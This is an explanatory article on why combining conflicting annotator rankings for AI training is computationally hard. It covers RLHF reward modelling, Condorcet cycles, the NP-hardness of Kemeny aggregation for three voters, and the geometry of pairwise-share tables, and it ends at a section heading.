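# Computational limits on aggregating human judgments for AI training

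## What is being aggregated, and what does it mean for that to be intractable?

Companies that build AI language models train them partly on human judgments. People called annotators read several responses to the same prompt and mark the better ones, and the company adjusts the model until it tends to write the kind of responses they prefer. Annotators often disagree, so somewhere in the process their conflicting opinions have to be combined into one standard of good behaviour. Researchers in social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to turn individual preferences into collective decisions, have long worked on the same problem in elections. For several of the most natural ways to combine rankings, nobody knows a method that always gives the exact answer and stays fast as the number of options grows.

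### From comparisons to a trained model

The standard training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts with a model that has already learned to write from large amounts of text. For each prompt, the developer takes two responses, usually from the model itself, and asks an annotator which is better. Some developers instead ask for a ranking of several responses. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers often split these rankings into pairs.

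Next the developer fits a reward model, typically a neural network, which gives each response a numerical score r. Fitting it requires some assumption about how scores relate to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that an annotator prefers response a to response b is

σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula. When the annotators disagree, this training also works as a voting rule.

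In the last step the developer tunes the language model (the "policy") to earn high scores. The objective also contains a penalty that keeps the model from drifting too far from its starting point:

maximise: average reward − (1/β) × KL(new policy ‖ original policy).

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and β sets how strongly training favors high-scoring responses. The ideal solution multiplies each response's original probability by e^(βr), where r is the response's score, and then rescales the results. If two responses start out equally likely and their scores differ by half a point, then with β = 5 the higher-scoring one ends up about twelve times as likely as the other. Halpern and colleagues conclude that aggregation errors that look minor in the reward model can become large in the finished system.

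In one variant, direct preference optimization, developers train the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. In another, constitutional AI, a second AI model makes the comparisons, guided by a written list of principles. The disagreement then shifts to the principles. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that someone must still decide who has a say in the principles and how to combine their views.

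### When estimation turns into aggregation

RLHF methods assume that a true reward function exists and that annotators report it with some noise. Under this assumption, disagreement is error that averages out with more data. The assumption has worked well on tasks where evaluators largely agree. But on questions where people hold different values, there may be no true score to recover, and giving each response a single score then favours some people's values over others'.

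A small case makes the difficulty exact. A user asks for a one-sided essay on a disputed policy. Response a is the essay as requested, response b is the essay with a paragraph of counterarguments, and response c is a neutral overview in place of the essay. Social choice theory calls such options candidates. Nine annotators rank them, best first:

- four annotators: a, b, c
- three annotators: b, c, a
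- two annotators: c, a, b

Each of these rankings is reasonable. The last two annotators, for instance, would like the model to stay neutral, but if it does write the essay, they want it to do so fully. The full list of rankings is the *profile*. For each pair of candidates, the *majority margin* is the number of annotators who prefer the first minus the number who prefer the second.

| Pair | Prefer the first | Prefer the second | Majority margin |
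|---|---|---|---|
| a against b | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| b against c | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| c against a | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The *majority graph* represents this table with an arrow from the winner to the loser of each pair, weighted by the margin. Here the arrows form a *Condorcet cycle*, from a to b to c and back to a. No reward model r can agree with all three majorities, because r(a) > r(b) and r(b) > r(c) imply r(a) > r(c), while the third majority requires r(c) > r(a).

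Each annotator in the example has consistent preferences, but the group's majority preferences form a cycle. Nine thousand annotators divided in the same proportions would produce the same majorities, so the cycle does not come from a small sample, and paying for more annotators would not remove it.

Real feedback data contain less information than the example. Each annotator typically sees a few pairs, so the developer never observes the profile, and most of the methods that Halpern and colleagues survey take only the pairwise shares as input. Different profiles can produce the same shares. If one annotator ranks a, b, c and another ranks c, b, a, every pair is tied. Every pair is also tied if the two rank b, a, c and c, a, b, even though both now put a in the middle instead of b.

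### What "NP-hard" means

Counting majorities takes little computation. Twenty candidates form 190 pairs, and a computer can tally each pair by going once through the annotators. The number of possible rankings grows much faster, from 6 for three candidates to about 3.6 million for ten and about 2.4 × 10^18 for twenty. Checking every ranking of twenty candidates at a billion per second would take about 77 years. But how hard a problem is depends on whether a shortcut exists, not just on the number of possible answers. Sorting twenty numbers, for example, also means picking one order out of 2.4 × 10^18, and any computer does it instantly.

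*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) describes computational complexity theory as the study of the time, memory and randomness that problems require. The field usually treats a problem as tractable if some algorithm solves it in *polynomial time*, meaning that the number of steps stays below a constant multiple of some fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that such an algorithm can answer. The class NP contains those for which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time.

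In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of deciding whether Facebook has 300 users who are all friends with one another. Checking a given list of 300 names is quick, since it takes 44,850 friendship lookups, but nobody knows a way to find such a list that is significantly faster than trying every group of 300.

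Theorists compare the difficulty of problems using *reductions*. A reduction translates every instance of one problem, in polynomial time, into an instance of another with the same answer, so a fast algorithm for the second would also solve the first quickly. A problem is *NP-hard* if every problem in NP reduces to it, and *NP-complete* if it is also in NP. The textbook example is 3-SAT, which asks whether some assignment of truth values meets every condition in a list, where each condition requires at least one of three statements (or their negations) to be true. Researchers typically prove that a voting rule is NP-hard by showing how to encode any instance of a known NP-hard problem as a profile of rankings.

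Only yes-or-no questions can be NP-complete, so the problem of finding the best ranking can be NP-hard but not NP-complete. The yes-or-no version, "Is there a ranking with a total penalty of at most k?", can be NP-complete, provided a computer can quickly calculate the penalty of any given ranking.

An NP-hardness proof concerns the worst case. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm solves every instance correctly, but typical instances may still be easy. For example, when every pair of candidates has a majority winner and the majority preferences contain no cycle, sorting the candidates by their number of majority wins gives a ranking that agrees with every majority. Fortnow argues more generally, in Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), that AI and other advances in computing have already delivered most of the practical benefits that P = NP would bring, while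 cryptographic codes remain unbroken.

NP-hardness describes how computation time grows as inputs get larger, so small instances can still be solved instantly. For example, ten candidates have few enough rankings that a laptop can try them all.

The definition concerns only exact answers. A ranking that scores within a few percent of the best may be easy to find even when the best one is hard to find. For other problems, such as finding the largest group of mutual friends, even a crude approximation is NP-hard. Because the difficulty of approximation varies so much between problems, it has to be studied separately for each voting rule.

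### Where P versus NP stands

Either every NP-complete problem has a polynomial-time algorithm or none does. The P versus NP question is which of these is true. AI systems settled many famous open problems in 2026, but P versus NP was still open at the start of December. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated December 4, discusses the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier-Stokes problem and reports no solution of P versus NP. Most researchers still expect that P ≠ NP.

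In October, however, OpenAI and then Anthropic refuted the exponential time hypothesis, the conjecture that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c > 0, where n is the number of variables. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports that by November two theorists, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass, had an elementary 18-page proof of the same result. Ryan Williams, a complexity theorist at MIT, responded that the field should take the possibility of P = NP slightly more seriously, according to Raw Story's *'God help us'* (2026).

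The direct effect on combining rankings is slight. The new algorithm takes about 2^(n log log n / √(log n)) steps, which is less than exponential but far more than polynomial. It also does not speed up NP problems in general. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that translating a problem such as the travelling salesman into 3-SAT adds so many variables that the gain disappears. But theorems of the form "if the exponential time hypothesis holds, this problem takes at least so long" have lost their premise, though their conclusions may still be true. NP-hardness proofs never relied on that premise.

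The result also shows that an asymptotic theorem may imply little about inputs of realistic size. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the paper's parameters that even the faster of its two algorithms is just exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

Evidence on the other side came in November, when Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. Aaronson (2026) recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that theorists had regarded this problem as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s. It is unclear whether a proof of P ≠ NP will follow soon, and Fortnow doubts it. In June he wrote that the field had no viable approach, because a proof must rule out every possible polynomial-time algorithm, including ones that work in ways nobody has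 imagined. In December, after the VP ≠ VNP proofs, he still advised readers not to expect AI to settle the question soon.

Nobody knows a fast exact method for any NP-hard problem, and a proof that P ≠ NP would show that none exists. If P = NP were proved instead, that would remove the barrier in principle, but the resulting algorithm might still be too slow to run.

### Three meanings of "faithful"

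Only a precisely stated problem can be NP-hard, and "combine these judgments faithfully" is not yet precise, because "faithfully" can mean at least three things here. A method can be faithful in one sense but not in another.

A faithful result can mean one that is *exactly optimal under a stated rule*. The rule scores each possible result, and the faithful result is the one with the best score. The Kemeny rule, for instance, looks for the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual pairwise judgments. Optimality is always relative to the rule, so computing a result exactly doesn't settle which rule to use. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three candidates in which three well-known rules produce three different rankings, each with a different winner. The Borda count, which awards two points for a first place and one for a second, gives C, B, A. Instant runoff,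 which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places, gives A, B, C. Ranked pairs, which resolves the majority cycle in the example by dropping its narrowest majority, gives B, C, A.

It can also mean *true to how the population is divided*. Two thirds of the nine annotators prefer a to b and one third prefer b to a, but a single ranking can reflect only one of those preferences. A system that drew one of the three rankings at random, with probabilities 4/9, 3/9 and 2/9, would reproduce the annotators' split on every pair. Language models already choose their responses at random, and Conitzer and colleagues suggest that always giving the same answer to a controversial question may be unfair.

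Finally, a method can be faithful in the sense that it *satisfies stated axioms*, general conditions that any acceptable method should meet. Pareto optimality requires the result to rank a above b if every annotator prefers a to b. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if some attainable ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the result is that ranking. Such axioms can rule out very little in a given case. The nine annotators don't all agree on any pair, and their majorities form a cycle, so neither axiom applies. All six possible rankings satisfy both axioms, including c, b, a, which no annotator chose and which contradicts two of the three majorities.

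## Why is it hard to find the ranking that best fits everyone's judgments?

Neither axiom rules out any of the six rankings of the essay responses, so we need a rule that scores each ranking to choose among them. In 1959 the mathematician John Kemeny proposed choosing the ranking that differs as little as possible from the voters' rankings. Peters (2026), in *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters*, calls this probably the most famous method for combining rankings. Finding the exact Kemeny ranking is NP-hard, even with three voters.

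### The Kemeny ranking

The *Kendall tau distance* between two rankings is the number of pairs that they put in opposite order. The rankings a, b, c and b, c, a are at distance 2, because they agree on b and c but disagree on the two pairs that involve a. A *Kemeny ranking* is a ranking with the smallest total distance to the annotators' rankings.

The nine annotators make 27 pairwise judgments between them, three each, and the cost of a ranking is the number of these judgments that it contradicts. The ranking a, b, c contradicts the three annotators who prefer b to a, the two who prefer c to b and the five who prefer c to a, so it costs 10. The other rankings cost more:

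| Ranking | Contradicted on a and b | On b and c | On a and c | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 3 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| b, c, a | 6 | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| b, a, c | 6 | 2 | 5 | 13 |
| c, a, b | 3 | 7 | 4 | 14 |
| a, c, b | 3 | 7 | 5 | 15 |
| c, b, a | 6 | 7 | 4 | 17 |

With more candidates, the hard part is finding the cheapest ranking without going through them all.

In 1978, Young and Levenglick gave the main theoretical argument for Kemeny's rule by proving that it is the only rule that counts all voters equally and meets three conditions. First, it treats the candidates alike, so renaming them changes only the names in the result. Second, if two groups of annotators scored separately share any optimal rankings, those shared rankings are exactly the optimal ones for the combined group. Third, it never places b directly above a when a majority prefers a to b (a further clause covers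 ties).

It is easy to show that Kemeny's rule meets these conditions, and the hard part of the theorem is proving that no other rule does. Disagreements add up over annotators, so a ranking with the fewest disagreements in each of two groups also has the fewest in the combined group. If a ranking placed b directly above a when most annotators preferred a, swapping the two would reduce the total disagreement without changing the order of any other pair. In the example, this condition on neighbours eliminates three of the six rankings, including c, b, a. It does not eliminate a, b, c, which puts a above c against a majority of five to four, because b stands between them. Kemeny's rule also satisfies Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency.

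A second argument for the Kemeny ranking assumes that a correct ranking exists and that annotators disagree because they make mistakes in reporting it. In the Mallows model, a standard model of such mistakes, the probability of reporting a given ranking is proportional to φ^d, where d is the ranking's distance from the correct one and φ is a number between 0 and 1. Multiplying the probabilities of all nine reports gives a product proportional to φ raised to the total distance. The Kemeny ranking has the smallest total distance, so it makes the reports most probable and is the maximum-likelihood estimate under this model. With φ = ½, the nine reports are four times as likely if a, b, c is correct as they are if b, c, a is correct, and 128 times as likely as they are if c, b, a is correct.

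So the rule makes sense whether you think annotators are estimating a true ranking or want different things.

### The same problem as breaking cycles

The link between Kemeny rankings and hard problems runs through the majority graph. Take a pair in which most annotators prefer a to b. A ranking that puts a above b contradicts the minority. A ranking that puts b above a contradicts the majority, whose size is the minority plus the majority margin. Every ranking therefore pays for the minority on every pair, and pays the margin on top wherever it goes against the majority:

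total cost = sum of all minorities + total weight of the majority arrows that the ranking reverses.

In the example, the minorities are 3, 2 and 4, which add up to 9. The ranking a, b, c reverses only the arrow from c to a, which has weight 1, so its total disagreement is 9 + 1 = 10. The ranking c, b, a reverses the arrows from a to b and from b to c, which have weights 3 and 5, so its total disagreement is 9 + 3 + 5 = 17. The sum of the minorities is the same for every ranking, so a Kemeny ranking is one that reverses the least total weight.

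This is the *feedback arc set* problem, the problem of finding the lightest set of arrows whose removal leaves a graph without cycles. Removing the arrows that a ranking reverses always leaves no cycles, because all the others point down the ranking. Conversely, if removing a set of arrows leaves no cycles, one can rank the candidates so that every remaining arrow points down, which means the ranking reverses only removed arrows.

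So far this shows only that a fast method for feedback arc sets would find Kemeny rankings. To prove that Kemeny rankings are hard to find, one has to go the other way and turn any given graph into a profile of rankings. McGarvey found out how in 1953. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra (2021), in *Kemeny Consensus Complexity*, use a version with two voters for each arrow. For an arrow from a to b among the candidates a, b, c and d, the two rankings are

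- a, b, c, d
- d, c, a, b

Both voters prefer a to b and disagree on every other pair, so together they add 2 to the margin of a over b and leave all other margins unchanged. Adding such a pair of voters for each arrow can produce any graph, with weight 2 on every arrow. In 1987 Debord extended the result to graphs with arbitrary weights, as long as the margins are all even or all odd. This restriction is unavoidable because every margin has the same parity as the number of voters.

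Feedback arc set is one of the 21 problems that Richard Karp proved NP-complete in 1972. Karp's reduction starts from vertex cover, the problem of finding the fewest points in a network such that every link touches at least one of them. It splits each point v into two, v and v′, with an arrow from v to v′. For each link between v and w, it adds arrows from v′ to w and from w′ to v. Every link then creates a cycle, v → v′ → w → w′ → v, and removing the arrow from v to v′ breaks all the cycles that pass through v. Removing the arrow from v′ to w is never better than removing the arrow from w to w′, because every cycle that uses the first also uses the second. A smallest set of arrows that breaks every cycle therefore consists of the arrows from v to v′ for each point v in a smallest vertex cover.

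Together, these steps show that a fast algorithm for Kemeny rankings could also be used to find smallest feedback arc sets, and therefore smallest vertex covers, and therefore to solve every problem in NP. Peters credits the NP-hardness proof to Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989), in *Voting schemes for which it can be difficult to tell who won*. They also suggested a class of "impracticality theorems", which state that any fair voting scheme must require excessive computation in the worst case. Young and Levenglick's conditions supply one example. Only Kemeny's rule meets all three, so anyone who insists on them has to solve an NP-hard problem.

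### How few annotators are enough

McGarvey's construction uses two voters for each arrow, so a graph on twenty candidates can take up to 380 rankings. The hardness proof therefore left open whether the problem might be easy for a small panel that ranks many candidates. *k-Majority Digraphs and the Hardness of Voting* (Bachmeier, Brandt and colleagues, 2017) explains that it takes on the order of m / log m voters to produce every graph on m candidates. If the number of voters stays fixed while the number of candidates grows, some majority graphs can never occur, and the hard ones might have been among them.

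The problem is easy with one or two voters. With one voter, that voter's ranking is optimal. With two, either voter's ranking is optimal, because it matches both voters on every pair where they agree, and any ranking must contradict exactly one of them on each pair where they disagree.

Finding the best-fitting ranking is already computationally hard with four voters. Dwork and colleagues showed this in 2001 in work on merging search engine results. Biedl and colleagues corrected a small error in the proof in 2009, and Bachmeier and colleagues later shortened it. The proof starts with any directed graph and puts a new candidate in the middle of each arrow, so that a → b becomes a → e → b. The smallest number of arrows that must be removed to break every cycle stays the same, because removing half of an arrow has the same effect as removing all of it. The arrows into the midpoints and the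 arrows out of them form two collections of separate stars, in which one central candidate either beats or loses to several others. Two voters can produce any such collection by agreeing on how each centre compares with the other candidates in its star and disagreeing about every other pair, so four voters can produce both collections. The result extends to every larger even number of voters, because adding two voters with exactly opposite rankings changes no margin.

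The case with an odd number of voters was much harder to settle. An odd number rules out ties, so the majority graph is a *tournament*, with an arrow between every two candidates. The graphs in the earlier proofs have many pairs without an arrow, and adding the missing arrows creates new cycles that can far outnumber the old ones. Bang-Jensen and Thomassen asked in 1992 whether feedback arc set is NP-hard on tournaments, and the question stayed open until 2006. That year, Noga Alon proved that it is, building on a randomised reduction by Ailon, Charikar and Newman, and Vincent Conitzer found a more explicit proof.

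Conitzer's proof encodes a logical formula as a tournament, with six groups of candidates for each variable and one further candidate for each clause. *Kemeny is NP-hard for 7 Voters* (Peters, 2016) and a paper by Bachmeier and colleagues, including Peters, show that seven voters can produce slightly modified versions of these tournaments. Adding pairs of opposite voters again extends the hardness result to nine voters, eleven and so on, which left the cases of three and five voters open.

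### The proof for three

Dwork and colleagues raised the case of three voters in 2001, and it stayed open for 25 years. Conitzer's tournaments could not settle it, because three voters cannot produce some of them. In July 2026, Peters published a new reduction that works for three voters. Madarasi independently proved the same result in *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings* (2026), a manuscript that was essentially complete when Peters's paper appeared.

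An AI system found Peters's reduction. Peters had been asking language models for some time to prove hardness for five voters, with little success. He then gave the papers on tournaments and seven voters to GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI model run in a mode that makes heavy use of subagents, and warned it not to reuse Conitzer's construction. It found a proof for five voters after working autonomously for about 6 hours and 45 minutes. The proof was complicated, and one component used 26 candidates where the published version needs only six. Peters simplified it over many rounds with GPT 5.6 and Claude Fable 5, then asked for a proof for three voters, which GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra found in roughly four more hours. Peters simplified the argument further, formalised its correctness in Lean with the help of Claude models, and wrote the paper himself.

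The reduction starts from Max Cut, an NP-complete problem about networks. Given some points and the links between them, the task is to divide the points into a left side and a right side so that as many links as possible cross between them. Peters builds a tournament in which the best-fitting ranking of the candidates gives the best division of the points.

Each point of the network becomes six blocks of candidates, A to F. A block contains a large number M of candidates, who all relate to outsiders in the same way, so one can treat it as a single heavy candidate. The arrows mostly follow the alphabet, with A beating B, B beating C and so on, but three of them run backwards: D beats A, E beats B and F beats C. These arrows contain three cycles that have no arrow in common:

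- D → A → B → D
- E → B → C → E
- F → C → D → F

Any ranking has to reverse at least one arrow in each cycle, so it reverses at least three. Of the 720 possible orders of the six blocks, exactly two reverse only three: A, B, C, D, E, F and D, A, E, B, F, C. Peters uses the first order to represent a point on the left and the second to represent a point on the right. Reversing a fourth arrow between blocks would contradict M² more majorities, far more than any ranking could avoid contradicting elsewhere. An optimal ranking therefore has to place every point on the left or the right.

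Each link of the network then becomes two single candidates, ℓ and r, and the arrows between them and the blocks make the cost depend on the division. For example, among the six blocks of one endpoint, ℓ loses to A and beats the other five. If these blocks stand in the left order, ℓ fits between A and B without reversing any arrow. If they stand in the right order, D, A, E, B, F, C, no position is free of charge: placed at the top, ℓ is wrongly above A, and placed after A, it is wrongly below D. The arrows at the other endpoint have the same effect, and ℓ can take whichever position is cheaper. The candidate r works in the opposite way and is cheap when at least one endpoint is on the right. Leaving out the costs that are the same for every division, each link contributes:

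| Endpoints of the link | Cost from ℓ | Cost from r | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both left | 0 | M | M |
| One left, one right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both right | M | 0 | M |

Each link between the two sides reduces the ranking's total disagreement with the judgments by M. The comparisons among the ℓ and r candidates are too few to outweigh even one such reduction. The best-fitting ranking therefore corresponds to a division with the most links between the sides, so anyone who could find that ranking quickly could also solve Max Cut quickly.

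The last step is to show that three voters can produce this tournament. If they rank the six blocks of a point as AEFBCD, BDFACE and CDEABF, they produce each of the fifteen arrows between the blocks by two votes to one. Peters arranges the points in ascending order for two of the voters and in descending order for the third, then inserts the ℓ and r candidates so that all their arrows are also correct.

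Madarasi's proof also starts from Max Cut and uses six blocks per point with two optimal orders, but it has a different tournament and a single candidate for each link. In both constructions, every pair of candidates splits the voters two to one, so the problem is hard even when there are no large margins to weigh against small ones. Madarasi also shows that the problem remains hard in the Mallows model, which treats disagreement as noise, when the goal is to find the most likely correct ranking for a fixed φ.

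These results complete the classification by number of voters. Kemeny's rule is easy for one or two voters and NP-hard for every fixed number from three upwards. Ranking ten responses with three annotators is still easy, because the problem becomes hard only as the number of candidates grows. In Peters's construction, each block contains 1000(n + 1)⁴ candidates, where n is the number of points in the network, so a network with ten points becomes a ranking problem with more than 800 million candidates.

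### Naming the winner and checking the answer

A developer may only need to know which response comes first, but that question is harder still in a formal sense. To show that some ranking has a total disagreement of at most k with the judgments, it is enough to present the ranking. To show that a is the Kemeny winner, one must present a ranking with a on top and also show that no other ranking has less total disagreement, and nobody knows a short proof of that in general.

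Lampis (2021), in *Determining a Slater Winner is Complete for Parallel Access to NP*, explains that such questions belong to the complexity class Θ₂ᵖ (read "theta-two-p"). This class contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time with a device that instantly answers any yes-or-no question in NP, if it may ask only a logarithmic number of questions, or else a polynomial number all at once. With this device, the computer can find the lowest possible number of disagreements between a ranking and the annotators' judgments by repeatedly halving the range of possibilities. It asks whether some ranking has at most 10,000 disagreements, then at most 5,000, and so on. For a hundred annotators and twenty candidates, the number lies between 0 and 19,000, so fifteen questions are enough. One more question settles whether a ranking with candidate a on top reaches that minimum. Theorists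 strongly suspect that Θ₂ᵖ is larger than NP.

Hemaspaandra, Spakowski and Vogel proved in 2005 that deciding whether a given candidate is a Kemeny winner is complete for Θ₂ᵖ, which makes it as hard as any problem in that class. Lampis showed that this holds with only seven voters, and Madarasi with only three. Madarasi proved the same for a narrower question, whether some optimal ranking, or every optimal ranking, puts candidate a above candidate b. A developer would face this problem when replacing conflicting labels on a single pair of responses with their order in the Kemeny ranking. The answer can depend on all the other candidates, and no known method avoids solving the whole problem in the worst case.

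It is also hard to check whether a given ranking is the best fit. Suppose a company claims that it has published the Kemeny ranking of its annotators' judgments, and an auditor with all the data wants to verify this. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra proved that deciding whether such a claim is true is *coNP-complete*. For problems in the class coNP, every "no" answer has a proof that a computer can check quickly, but a "yes" answer may not. The auditor can disprove a false claim by presenting a ranking that fits the judgments better, though finding one may take very long. A true claim may have no short proof. If every true claim of this kind had one, then NP would equal coNP, which most theorists doubt. According to Madarasi, the problem remains coNP-complete with three voters.

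Some rankings are still easy to prove optimal. In the nine-annotator example, the three majorities form a cycle, so every ranking has to reverse at least one of their arrows, and the lightest has weight 1. Every ranking therefore disagrees with at least 9 + 1 = 10 judgments. The ranking a, b, c disagrees with exactly 10, so it is optimal. Peters's proof uses the same kind of argument for the six blocks. An auditor could ask a company to supply a lower bound like this along with its ranking. The coNP-completeness result implies only that such bounds will not always match the true optimum, unless NP = coNP.

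The difficulty of checking a result does not protect it from people who want to influence it. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra consider a group of voters who coordinate to make a particular ranking win. Their best strategy is for every member to submit that ranking, and if this fails, no other combination of votes from the group will work. Colluding annotators can therefore choose their best votes without any computation, even though checking whether they have succeeded is coNP-complete.

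### When agreement makes the problem easy

All of these hardness proofs depend on majorities that contradict one another, which cannot happen when more than two thirds of the annotators agree on every pair. Suppose that more than two thirds prefer a to b, more than two thirds prefer b to c, and more than two thirds prefer c to a. Fewer than a third disagree with each majority, so the three groups of dissenters cannot include everyone, and at least one annotator must agree with all three majorities. No single ranking can do that, so a cycle of three is impossible. Because every pair has a majority preference, ruling out cycles of three also rules out longer ones.

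If more than two thirds of annotators agree on every pair, the majority preferences form a ranking, and this is the only Kemeny ranking. A computer can find it about as fast as it can count the votes. Madarasi proved that if the guaranteed level of agreement is two thirds or less, then for any fixed number of annotators from three upwards, finding a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard, the winner question is complete for Θ₂ᵖ, and checking a claimed optimum is coNP-complete. With nine annotators, for instance, the problem is easy if at least seven are guaranteed to agree on every pair, but not if the guarantee is only six. Three annotators who split every pair two to one are exactly at the two-thirds threshold.

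The guarantee applies only if every pair meets the threshold, so one closely contested pair is enough to lose it. A particular case can still be easy without the guarantee. The nine annotators split five to four on c and a, and finding their Kemeny ranking took only a few lines of arithmetic. The threshold separates conditions under which every case is easy from conditions under which some cases are hard. How much real annotators agree has to be measured.

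Other kinds of regularity in people's opinions help less than one might hope. Suppose that people and candidates can be placed as points on a two-dimensional map, and that people always prefer the candidate closer to them. Peters notes that Kemeny's rule is NP-hard even then.

### The cyclic part of the majorities

Zwicker (2018), in *Cycles and Intractability in a Large Class of Aggregation Rules*, traces the difficulty to a specific component of the majority margins. One can split any table of margins into two parts in exactly one way. In the *acyclic* part, each margin is the difference between two scores, one for each candidate. The *cyclic* part consists of flows that run around in circles, like currents in a loop of wire. For the nine annotators the split looks like this:

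| Pair | Margin | Acyclic part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| b over c | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| c over a | 1 | −2 | 3 |

The scores behind the acyclic part are the candidates' Borda scores, up to scaling. Here a and b have equal scores and c has a lower one, so the Borda rule ties a and b for first place. The cyclic part favours a over b, which breaks the tie in the Kemeny ranking. If the cyclic part were zero, Kemeny's rule would always agree with the Borda rule, and we could find the best ranking by adding up points and sorting.

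The margins can have a cyclic part even when the majorities contain no cycle. Suppose a beats b by 5 votes, b beats c by 5, and a beats c by only 1. The majorities are consistent, but the margins can't be differences between scores, because then a would beat c by 10. Zwicker calls such cycles hidden. They don't affect the result of Kemeny's rule, because a ranking that agrees with every majority is optimal whatever the margins are.

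Hidden cycles do matter when sorting candidates into a few levels, as a committee might sort job applications into strong, possible and weak. Zwicker generalised Kemeny's rule to this task by scoring each sorting on the margins between candidates on different levels. With two levels the problem is easy. Following a cycle of candidates back to its start takes as many steps down a level as up, so the cyclic part cancels out and only the Borda scores count. With three levels, a cycle can go down in two steps and come back up in one. The cyclic part then no longer cancels out, and the problem becomes NP-hard even if the majorities contain no visible cycle.

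The difficulty also depends on the form of the annotators' judgments. If each annotator only sorts all the responses into good and bad, the margin of a over b is the number of annotators who approve of a minus the number who approve of b. This is a difference between scores, so the cyclic part is zero and the best ranking orders the responses by number of approvals. But these judgments contain less information, since an annotator who approves of two responses can't report which is better.

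## Why is it hard to match the way a population is divided?

Even an exact Kemeny ranking is a single ranking, so using it overrules every annotator who disagrees with it on some pair. A developer who wants the finished system to reflect how the annotators are divided needs more than one reward model.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes training a small group of reward models and giving each one a weight. The group is *pairwise calibrated* if, for every pair of responses a and b, the reward models that score a above b have a total weight equal to the share of annotators who prefer a to b. For the nine annotators, a group with one reward model for each of their three rankings, weighted by the share of people who hold it, is perfectly calibrated. The developer then tunes a separate language model on each reward model. The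 system can pick one of these language models at random for each request, in proportion to the weights, let users choose the one that suits them, or collect answers from all of them and show the range.

Developers rarely have the full rankings, so they have to work backwards from the pairwise shares to a group of reward models.

### Which tables of shares are possible

Suppose a developer's data show that 80% of annotators prefer a to b, 80% prefer b to c, and 80% prefer c to a. A consistent ranker can hold at most two of these three preferences, because all three together form a cycle. In any population of consistent rankers, the three shares can therefore sum to at most 200%. Here they sum to 240%, so either some annotators contradict themselves or different people labelled different pairs.

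The three shares can all reach two thirds, but they cannot all exceed it. Smeulders, Regenwetter and Spieksma illustrate this in *A Non-Parametric Test of Stochastic Preferences* with Jane, who chooses pizza over sushi, sushi over steak and steak over pizza, each two times out of three. Her choices look irrational, but she always goes to the nearest restaurant and is equally likely to set out from home, the library or the gym. Each starting point gives a different ranking, and the three rankings together produce the cycle.

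The *linear ordering polytope* is the set of all tables of pairwise shares that some population of consistent rankers could produce. A table for m candidates has m(m − 1)/2 independent entries, one for each pair, so it is a point in a space with that many dimensions. A single ranking gives a table of zeros and ones, which is a corner of the polytope, and every other table in the polytope is a weighted average of corners. With three candidates, the polytope is a cube with two corners cut off. Six of the cube's eight corners represent the six possible rankings, and the two that are cut off represent the two directions of the cycle.

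The nine annotators' preference fractions lie exactly on one of the cuts, since 6/9 + 7/9 + 5/9 = 2. Each annotator must therefore hold exactly two of the three majority preferences. Only the rankings (a, b, c), (b, c, a) and (c, a, b) do so, and solving three equations recovers their weights of 4/9, 3/9 and 2/9.

With more candidates, the same triangle condition applies to every three of them. *Primary Facets of Order Polytopes* (Doignon and Rexhep, 2015) cites Dridi's 1980 proof that these conditions rule out every impossible table when there are at most five candidates, but not when there are six or more.

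A table of preferences among six candidates can meet every triangle condition and still match no possible group of annotators. For example, the candidates could be three drafts, each in an original and a revised version. The table shows all annotators preferring every revision to the originals of the other two drafts, and an even split on every other pair, including each original and its own revision. But anyone who preferred both original 1 to revision 1 and original 2 to revision 2 would have a circular ranking, with original 1 above revision 1, revision 1 above original 2, original 2 above revision 2, and revision 2 above original 1. Each annotator can therefore prefer the original for at most one draft, so the three shares in favour of the originals can sum to at most 100%, but in the table they sum to 150%. *On the Linear Ordering Problem and the Rankability of Data* (2021) counts 120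 conditions of this type for six candidates, alongside 40 triangle conditions.

The total number of conditions, including the requirement that no share is negative, grows very fast:

| Candidates | Conditions that define the polytope |
|---|---|
| 3 | 8 |
| 4 | 20 |
| 5 | 40 |
| 6 | 910 |
| 7 | 87,472 |
| 8 | at least 488,602,996 |

*Extended Formulations for Order Polytopes through Network Flows* (2017) knew of no complete list for more than seven candidates.

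### From a membership test to feedback arc set

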